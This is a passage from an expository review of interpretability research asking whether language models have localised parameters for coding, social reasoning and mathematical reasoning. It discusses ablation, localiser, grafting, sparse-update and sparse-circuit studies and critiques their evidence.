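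In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the damage went far beyond programming. The model lost more than three quarters of its mathematics score, and its perplexity nearly doubled. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Mistral is a better example of a selective effect. Its HumanEval score also fell to zero, but it scored about the same as the control on HellaSwag and only 7 points lower in mathematics.

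HumanEval is also unusually sensitive to damage, because a single wrong token can make a whole program fail. If damage gave each token of a 60-token program a 5% chance of being wrong, fewer than 5% of programs would be free of errors. The same damage might rarely change which of HellaSwag's four continuations a model chooses. Some of the contrast between programming and HellaSwag may therefore come from the tests rather than the parameters.

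The results for smaller regions show that a general decline can't explain the whole effect. With a cut-off of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.7 on HumanEval and 40.5 on GSM8K, with a perplexity of 15.48. At 0.25%, HumanEval fell to 3.7, but GSM8K rose to 47.5 and perplexity improved to 13.78. Raising the cut-off therefore made the model much worse at programming, but not at mathematics or predicting text. Perplexity can improve with a higher cut-off because the Wikipedia list grows too, which spares some of the parameters needed for ordinary text. These are single runs, so the small improvement in mathematics may be noise.

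### The coding region after compression and fine-tuning

Kum and colleagues then asked whether a region found in one version of a model still matters in another. They tested three quantisation methods, which stored each weight in 4 bits, and three pruning methods, which set 30% of the weights to zero. They also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. For LoRA, they found the region in a fully fine-tuned copy of the model and removed it from a copy trained with LoRA on the same 500 examples.

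In nearly all of the 21 pairings of three models with seven methods, removing the original region from the changed model reduced its HumanEval programming score to zero or close to it. The matched controls preserved between 61% and 115% of that score.

Repeating the search on the changed model gave a different list of parameters, which included between 22% and 73% of the original region, with a median of about 60%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different text samples recovered at least 92%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. In 20 of the 21 pairs, removing the parameters on both lists did more damage than removing those on only one. In the quantised Llama-3.2-3B, for example, removing the 4.2 million shared parameters from one version cut its HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6, while removing the 6.1 million found only in the original region lowered it only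 to 18.9. But removing the shared parameters alone reduced the score to zero in only four pairs.

The exception was Llama-3.1-8B after the simplest form of pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The two lists overlapped least in that case, and changing the parameters found only in the new list did the most damage.

It isn't surprising that the region still matters, because quantisation and pruning leave most weights close to their old values, and LoRA started from the same pretrained model. General bottlenecks also persist. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after instruction tuning, and Qin and colleagues report that critical neurons survive fine-tuning. Persistence is useful for editing a compressed model, but we can't infer from it that a region serves only one ability.

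### Telling a bottleneck from a specialised part

Several other tests can separate the two explanations:

| Test | General bottleneck | Part that serves one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part and test other tasks of similar difficulty and answer length | The other tasks fail too | The other tasks survive |
| Select parameters for a second task with the same method | The two sets overlap heavily, or removing either one harms both tasks | Removing each set harms mainly its own task |
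| Damage a different part until perplexity rises by the same amount | The target task falls about as far | The target task falls much less |
| Replace the part's output with its usual average | Performance may return, if the output is normally constant | Performance stays low, because the output has to vary with the text |

The last test, which replaces an output with its average, gives clear evidence only when performance returns. The average should work well for a massive activation, which is nearly constant. A part that keeps words in order is also a general bottleneck, but an average would not replace it because its output varies with the text.

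If a model had a part specifically for beliefs, removing it should leave the model able to say where the keys are, who moved them and where an old photograph shows them. The model should also still be able to say where James thinks the keys are if he watched them being moved. It should make errors when James's belief differs from the facts, and its wrong answers should fluently name the wrong place rather than be strings of commas.

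The coding region does fairly well on the first test in Mistral and poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. Kum and colleagues did not run the second test, because they looked for a region only for programming. Researchers could run it by finding a region for mathematics in the same way, removing it, and checking whether the model can still program. If the HumanEval score fell to zero again, the coding region would look much more like a set of parameters that the model needs for any long, exact answer.

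## Do models have a separate set of neurons for social reasoning?

Several research groups have looked for a set of neurons that a language model uses for social reasoning and little else. Most borrowed a method from brain imaging and got inconsistent results. A larger study comparing 46 tasks in six models found neurons that mattered more for social tasks than for others, but the effect was modest, and none of the social tasks involved a false belief.

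### The method in people

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a functional localiser to look for brain regions that respond more to stories in which a character has a false belief than to stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Volunteers read both kinds of short story in a brain scanner. Researchers run the procedure on each person separately because the exact position of a region varies between people.

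Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2003 that the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain's right side, is selective in this way. According to a 2022 study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity there also encodes what someone believes, whether or not the belief is true. Callejas and colleagues questioned the photograph comparison in a 2011 paper, asking in the title whether it was a test of "theory of mind or working memory".

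A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Studies of patients with brain damage can help show whether it does. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, who have severe trouble with language but can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. So theory of mind in adults doesn't seem to depend on the language areas. The studies don't show whether it depends on the temporoparietal junction, because that region wasn't damaged in these patients.

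### The same stories, given to language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same ten belief stories and ten photograph stories that neuroscientists use. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a rainy ball game tied 3–3, expecting it to be postponed, but the game ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. In one photograph story, books from the early 1900s describe a country's booming economy, but the economy later collapses.

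The researchers recorded the residual stream after every layer, averaged over the tokens of each story. They call each coordinate at each layer a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 units. These are not neurons in the sense of entries in a feed-forward block. For each unit, they compared its average activation $\bar a$ in the two sets of stories with a Welch's t-test:

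$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{belief}} - \bar a_{\text{photo}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{belief}}^2/10 + s_{\text{photo}}^2/10}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance between stories. They then set the 1% of units with the highest $t$ to zero and retested the model.

Taking the top 1% always yields a set of units, even if the model has nothing like a theory-of-mind network. With only 20 stories and no real difference between them, about 1% of units would have a $t$ above 2.5 by chance. Nearly all the evidence for such a network therefore has to come from the ablation.

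The researchers first tried the method on language, comparing 240 sentences with 240 lists of made-up words. It worked in all ten models they ablated. Removing Llama-2-13B's language units cut its score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark where guessing would score 50%, from 84.8% to 51.4%. Removing the same number of random units left it at 83.6%. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

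However, the result is much stronger evidence that these units are necessary than that their role is specific. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand any question asked in words, so it fails at everything. The patients with damaged language areas, by contrast, could still reason about beliefs.

For theory of mind, they tested ten models on ToMi, a set of automatically generated stories like the Sally-Anne test, with 231 false-belief and 389 true-belief questions. Three models averaged between 48% and 52% across the two question types before any units were removed, so they had almost no theory-of-mind ability that removal could impair. The table shows the other seven. Each cell gives accuracy for the intact model, then after removing the localised units, then after removing random units.

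| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 / 65 / 77 | 75 / 75 / 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 / 64 / 70 | 66 / 62 / 68 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 79 / 63 / 73 | 66 / 66 / 64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 / 49 / 60 | 68 / 70 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 / 94 / 92 | 42 / 45 / 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 / 77 / 47 | 59 / 57 / 60 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 51 / 18 / 18 | 86 / 98 / 97 |

In the first four models, removing the localised units lowered false-belief scores by 14 to 16 points and barely lowered true-belief scores. But a bias towards the object's current location could produce the same pattern, so the sum of the two scores is a better guide, as it was for the OLMo 2 models. By that measure, removing the localised units did more damage than removing random ones in three of the four models, and slightly less in Llama-2-13B. Mistral-7B is the clearest case. When the researchers removed 2% of its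 units instead of 1%, its false-belief score fell to 40%, compared with 67% after random removal.

In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units did far more harm than removing targeted ones. One possible cause is the massive activations that occur in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream in many models. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so a random 1% of its units has about a 30% chance of including any given coordinate in at least one layer. If this is the cause, random units are a poor control for this kind of ablation, because they sometimes include one that the whole model depends on.

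Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), including two members of the same team, then tested the method more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They applied it to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters, using three sets of false-belief questions and 15 random draws for each model. Removing the top 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random units or the lowest-ranked ones. They also built a localiser for mathematics by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Removing the "mathematics" units lowered scores on all three sets of belief questions more than removing the "theory of mind" units.

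The bottom units in this ranking have the most negative $t$, so they respond more to stories about photographs than to stories about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active and were surprised that they mattered at all. But these units distinguish the two kinds of story as well as the top units do, so they are not a neutral control. The comparison with mathematics doesn't have this problem and is more damaging to the method.

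### Larger sets of stories

Ten stories of each kind may be too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones, modelled on material from four brain-imaging studies. They wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints.

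They first compared the scores of 48 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language benchmarks did. This is weak evidence for shared mechanisms, because better models are better at most things, and two language benchmarks don't adequately measure general reasoning ability.

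They ran the ablations on 20 models with an improved method. They ranked units by the absolute value of $t$, so that units responding more strongly to either condition counted. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units with the smallest differences between the two conditions. They also wrote more demanding comparisons, including a set of stories about economic games. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he ends up with. Both questions follow exactly the same story, so any difference in activation must come from the question.

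The table gives the estimated losses in log-odds, averaged over all models and all eight versions of the localiser. A loss of 0.25 would take a model from 70% to about 64.5%.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| The same, beyond the loss from control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
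| The same, beyond the loss from control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on general language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics beyond general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The localised units matter only slightly more than the control units. Removing the control units, which hardly distinguish the two conditions, causes about three quarters as much damage. For a model that starts at 70%, removing the localised units instead lowers the theory of mind score by a further one to two percentage points.

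The last row tests specificity. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that pragmatic ability would suffer more than general language ability. The estimate points in that direction, but its interval includes zero, so the prediction was not confirmed. The interval for general language is also so wide that the harm to general language could be as large as the harm to theory of mind.

The effects behind these averages differed widely between localisers. The one based on economic games had by far the strongest effect, with a loss of 0.59 on theory of mind, 0.49 more than the control. It was also the only one that credibly lowered general language scores. Two versions based on beliefs and desires had smaller effects in the predicted direction. For the other five, the control units did at least as much damage to theory of mind as the localised ones. Some of the units found with the game stories could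 reflect the kind of answer expected rather than social reasoning, because the researchers read the activations at the last token before the answer, where a model may already be preparing to name either a sum of money or a belief.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked 13 of the models which objects were in which box after reading a description. For most of the localisers, removing the units they identified hurt this task more than theory of mind or pragmatics. The researchers suggest that both abilities rely partly on keeping track of things. This fits the evidence that models usually learn to follow objects before beliefs, and it makes a dedicated social network less likely.

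### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that affect a model's answers on each of 46 tasks, then checked which tasks shared neurons. They did not use a localiser. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

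Each task consists of pairs of questions with a small difference that changes the answer. For example, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and the answer changes from joyful to sad. The researchers kept only pairs that the model got right in both versions. They then scored every feed-forward neuron with attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching like the ones that Li and Subramani used:

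$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all pairs and took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

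The overlap between two tasks' lists, measured in the same way as in Li and Subramani, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a clustering program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

When two tasks have lists of equal length with an overlap of $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their top neurons. Two tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23%, and two in different domains share about 6%. Two social tasks share about 16%, so most of the neurons that matter for one are not on the other's list. Tasks in different domains are still far from completely separate, since two random lists of this length would share about 0.1%.

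The researchers then tested how the neurons listed for one task affected the model on a different task. While the model did the second task, they set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative version of the question. The table shows the average results in percentage points of accuracy.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own tasks, own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks, own neurons | Loss on own tasks, other domains' neurons |
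|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The loss averaged 25.9 points for pairs of tasks within the same domain and 2.5 points for pairs from different domains. Formal reasoning raises the within-domain average considerably, because its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of those pairs. Many of these tasks are very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain average would be about 19 points.

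Social reasoning shows the smallest effect of the four domains. Performance on social tasks dropped by 7.9 points with neurons from other social tasks and by 3.7 points, nearly half as much, with neurons from other domains. Neither of the two comparisons for social reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146), while all six for the other domains were. Han and colleagues report this in their supplement but describe the asymmetry in the main text as holding for every domain.

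The intervention is also more like a transplant than a removal, because it gives the model information that points to the wrong answer. The researchers also tried ordinary removal in Qwen2.5-32B. Setting the social neurons to zero lowered scores on other social tasks by 1.5 points, and replacing them with their averages lowered scores by 1.9, compared with 5.6 for the transplant. Each removal lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 0.6 points. These differences were statistically significant, so the neurons are somewhat specific to social tasks, but this model can do those tasks almost as well without them.

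### Reasoning, or just related words?

Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. A model might therefore use similar neurons for two social tasks because they contain related words rather than because they require related reasoning. Han and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

First, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It did well on the language tasks but could not do the others, usually giving the same answer to both versions of a question. Its neurons for language were separate from those for the other tasks, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks.

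This makes it unlikely that the method would find four groups in whatever model it was applied to. The GPT-2 comparison is less convincing as a control for meaning. If GPT-2's answer hardly changes when "won" becomes "lost", the scores contain little signal, whatever its neurons represent. GPT-2 is also far weaker in every respect, including how well it handles word meanings. A more informative control would give a capable model the same social stories and ask about physical facts in them.

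Second, they measured how similar the tasks' prompts were and checked whether this similarity could reproduce the four groups. They scored each grouping from 0, for a match no better than chance, to 1, for a perfect match. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of meaning, a small model called SBERT that represents whole sentences, scored 0.39, and simple word counts scored 0.12. Being in the same domain still predicted how much two tasks' neurons overlapped after the researchers accounted for each measure of similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar meaning seems to explain a good part of the overlap, and a better measure of meaning might explain more.

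These measures covered the prompts but not the answers. The scores come from the last token before the answer, where a neuron that favours "sad" over "joyful" would rank highly even if it played no part in working out how Ali feels. Some tasks within a domain, such as the emotion tasks, share answers like these. Shared answers can't explain all the overlap in neurons, since sums in digits and sums in words share neurons despite having different answers, but they remain a serious alternative explanation for the social tasks.

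The parallel with the brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

### Can the two findings both be true?

Han and colleagues found largely different neurons for social reasoning and code. Sahin and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads matter for tasks about beliefs, photographs and Python variables. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different tasks and different parts of the model.

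The nine social tasks cover emotions, goals, relationships and norms, but only one asks directly about a belief. In that task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Nothing moves while Ali is away, so the model doesn't have to separate an outdated belief from the facts. The heads that Sahin and colleagues studied signal that kind of divergence, but they did not test whether those heads also help with emotions or norms. None of the 46 tasks used by Han and colleagues contrasts an outdated photograph with a current one, or a copied Python list with a shared one, so their study did not test whether false beliefs and outdated photographs share neurons.

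One study also examined feed-forward neurons, while the other examined attention heads. A model could use the same heads to choose between an old and a new version of events, then use different neurons depending on whether the answer is a street, a feeling or a number. Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits is consistent with this, since the neurons they found were much more specific to a task than whole heads and feed-forward blocks. But a head is a coarse unit, so two tasks could use the same one for different purposes. Sahin and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that a direction taken from photographs also changes answers about beliefs.

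The 0.1% cut-off also matters. The table shows what happened when Han and colleagues changed it. Overlap is averaged across all six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
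| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Han and colleagues explain that a longer list includes weaker and less specialised neurons, and that long lists overlap more for purely mathematical reasons. Both points are right, but the additional neurons still contribute substantially to the tasks. Including them more than doubles the loss within domains and increases the loss in other domains about eightfold. The most influential neurons for a task may be fairly specialised while much of the mechanism around them is shared.

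The photograph localiser could miss a shared mechanism. It selects units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs, so it would not select a head that responds equally to both. If a model handles false-belief tasks mostly by tracking outdated information, the localiser can detect only whatever else the model does in those tasks. That would help explain why its results have been so weak and variable.

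The shared heads are also not an obvious counterpart of the right temporoparietal junction. Activity in that region seems to encode what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true, while the heads signal that some representation is out of date, whatever its content. People presumably also need a general way to handle outdated information, which would not rule out a region that specialises in minds. A language model could likewise have both a general mechanism and one that specialises in minds.

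Researchers have given theoretical reasons to expect both shared and separate neurons. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to compress what it learns would reuse one mechanism for related tasks. Han and colleagues argue that separate neurons prevent interference, both when a model does several kinds of reasoning at once and when learning one skill might overwrite another. They add that saving energy, a common explanation for specialised regions in the brain, can't be the reason in a language model, because nothing in its training penalises active neurons. Neither argument lets us predict how much a particular pair of tasks should share.

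Sahin and colleagues published three months after Han and colleagues and do not cite them, so neither paper addresses the apparent conflict. A fairly simple experiment could address it by adding false-belief stories, outdated photographs and copied Python lists to the 46 tasks, then comparing the neurons and heads that matter for each. If the false-belief stories shared more neurons with the emotion and norm tasks than with the photographs, that would be good evidence for a set of social neurons that is also used for reasoning about beliefs. If they shared more with the photographs and Python lists instead, the social neurons that Han and colleagues found would play little part in reasoning about false beliefs.

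## Can a few parameters be enough to produce a capability?

Removing parameters can show that a capability depends on them. To show that they are enough to produce it, researchers have to put them into a model that lacks the capability, or keep them and remove everything else. Researchers have done both kinds of experiment, but mostly on tasks such as classifying film reviews, solving mathematics problems and completing lines of Python. What "enough" means depends on how much of the model stays in place, because a few parameters may produce a capability only by using what the rest of the model already provides.

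### Copying fine-tuned parameters into the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning on a task, then copied a few parameters from the fine-tuned version into the original. They call this grafting. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, the grafted model is

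$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is a sparse mask, with a one for each parameter to copy and a zero for every other parameter, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Most of the experiments used RoBERTa-base, an older model with roughly 100 million parameters that classifies text but doesn't chat. To find the mask, the researchers started with the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most. They then adjusted the list by gradient descent until the grafted model did well on the task. Copying the most-changed parameters without this adjustment worked much worse when the mask was this small.

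The final masks contained fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01% of the total. On tasks with one sentence, such as judging whether a review is positive, the fully fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% and the grafted ones 91.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, the averages were 84.3% and 80.9%. (These figures are for the larger of two training sets.)

Panigrahi and colleagues summarise this as recovering more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy, which makes the graft look slightly better than it is. In one task, the model judges whether a passage answers a question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The graft scored 84.7% and the full model 88.0%, so the graft recovered 96% of the full model's accuracy but only 91% of its accuracy above guessing.

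The other 99.99% of the parameters in the grafted model come from pretraining, and they do nearly all the processing of the sentences. When the researchers set the parameters outside the mask to zero instead, the model failed even when the mask covered 90% of the network. The 8,500 parameters therefore account for what fine-tuning added, but they can't classify a review by themselves.

Within that limit, the grafts were fairly specific. The researchers fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and found a mask for each. The masks barely overlapped, and copying the parameters for one task mostly improved performance on that task and closely related ones, such as another sentiment test. Combining the masks for several tasks kept about 70% of the gain on those tasks and had little effect on the others.

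The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. They fine-tuned most models with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, no small graft worked well unless they also penalised the total movement of the parameters. The same skill can apparently be stored in changes to a few parameters or to many. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) later reported grafts of similar quality on twelve language tasks, using a penalty on the size of the mask.

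### How many parameters does reinforcement learning change?

Some training seems to change only a minority of a model's parameters, even without a mask to restrict which ones can change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or training on preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters appeared not to have changed, whereas training models to imitate example answers usually changed nearly all of them. The changed parameters were spread over almost every weight matrix.

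They then repeated the training of two models, updating only those parameters. The resulting models had almost the same parameter values as those produced by ordinary training, and scored slightly higher on average. In one case, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training.

"Small" is relative here. Five per cent of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters, a share 5,000 times as large as 0.001%.

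Many of the "unchanged" parameters had also received updates that were too small to change their stored values. Models often store parameters in a 16-bit format with limited precision. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stay the same. A step must exceed roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size to change its stored value. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small steps can add up, so more of the 16-bit values change over a whole training run than in a single step.

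In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a measure that accounts for this rounding and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged. Raising the learning rate, which makes each step larger, removed most of the apparent sparsity.

Rounding doesn't explain why training changes some positions more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one model, trained with different data and methods, and found that the changed parameters overlapped more than chance would predict. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for random positions. This overlap reflects the original model more than the skill, since some versions were trained on mathematics and others on programming. When the researchers rotated some of the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, the overlap with the usual positions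 disappeared. A list of changed parameters therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which the weights are written.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer numbers. They started from LoRA, the method of training small corrections to a frozen model. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

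$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and capture its strongest directions. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

Changing any one of the 13 numbers in the title thus shifts entire weight matrices, whereas changing one of the model's existing parameters would alter only a single entry. The result is about how little information an update needs, and it isn't evidence that mathematical reasoning is located in a particular part of the model.

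The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH500 contains harder problems, and AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students. The average also includes three other tests.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
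| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and 196 produced 87% of it.

Morris and colleagues put most emphasis on a separate experiment, in which training 13 parameters on GSM8K alone raised accuracy on that test from 76% to 91%. But the same untrained model scores 88.2% in the table, which takes its figures for the untrained and fully trained models from other researchers. The difference between 76% and 88.2% must come from how the two groups ran the test, so part of the 15-point gain may be the model adapting to a prompt or an answer format.

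### Teaching an ability or drawing it out

Morris and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights already contain the knowledge needed for these problems, and that training only has to change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

The update's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to describe how to solve word problems, so the update must be selecting among behaviours that the other 7.6 billion parameters already make possible.

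Reinforcement learning of this kind works only if the model can already solve some of the problems, because the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the final answer is right. When Morris and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate written solutions by adjusting 13 parameters, its accuracy on GSM8K reached only 83%. They argue that imitation takes more capacity because the model must also absorb irrelevant details of the wording.

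Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate its own correct answers kept about 91% of its parameters unchanged, although training by imitation usually changes most of them. This further suggests that only a small update is needed to train a model to do something it already tends to do.

However, the frozen weights can make a behaviour possible without the model already having it. An increase from 3.3% to 16% on AIME means solving about five problems out of 30 instead of one. A small update might let a model combine steps that it could previously carry out only separately. Sampling many solutions from the model before the update would help check this. If it occasionally solves the same problems, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

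Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and it barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make its ability easier to draw out. They tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether training 13 parameters could improve performance on false-belief stories as much. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, post-training seemed to make an existing ability easier to elicit, which is consistent with a similar effect.

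### Keeping the circuit and removing the rest

A stricter test is to remove everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). To get models with small circuits, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

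Researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few parts of the model as possible while holding the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. Text that opens with a double quote, as in `print("hello`, must also end with one. An early feed-forward block contains one neuron that responds to any opening quote and another whose effect is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final token attends to the opening quote. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

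The circuit has 12 nodes joined by nine non-zero weights. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model still did the task almost perfectly with everything else disabled. Across the tasks, removing the circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance.

Even this test doesn't fully remove the rest of the model's contribution. The researchers used mean ablation, which fixes each of the other nodes at its average activation. A fixed node can't carry information about which quote opened the text, but it can still supply a constant that later parts of the model rely on. The circuit also depends on the model's representations of the tokens.

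Another kind of evidence comes from using a circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues' circuit for telling flat lists from nested ones averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal. The full model did start to fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close too many brackets by putting a stray bracket in an earlier comment. These successful predictions suggest that the model normally uses this circuit for the task.

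The task closest to belief tracking was remembering whether a variable held a set or a piece of text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns it a value, and a later head uses the name to find that place. This resembles the lookbacks that Llama uses to track beliefs.

Weight-sparse models have small circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero made the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both interpretability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

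The nine-weight circuit is good evidence that a transformer can do a simple task with very few parameters, but training had pushed the model towards such solutions. In an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, circuits for the same tasks were about 16 times as large at the same loss.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied a similar test to a small model trained on children's stories. They limited how many feed-forward neurons could be active at once, rather than how many weights could be nonzero. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven feed-forward neurons were enough to preserve 95% of that probability when the researchers set the rest to zero. One group of these neurons responds to a character being hungry, and reversing the hunger signal made "eat" much less likely.

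This seems to be the closest a test of this kind has come to a mental state, but it still isn't very close. The test left all the attention heads in place, and the 11 neurons reproduce only one prediction from one prompt. Circuits for other prompts had a median of 12 neurons. A model can also connect "hungry" with "eat" without representing what Jack wants.

### A search can create what it finds

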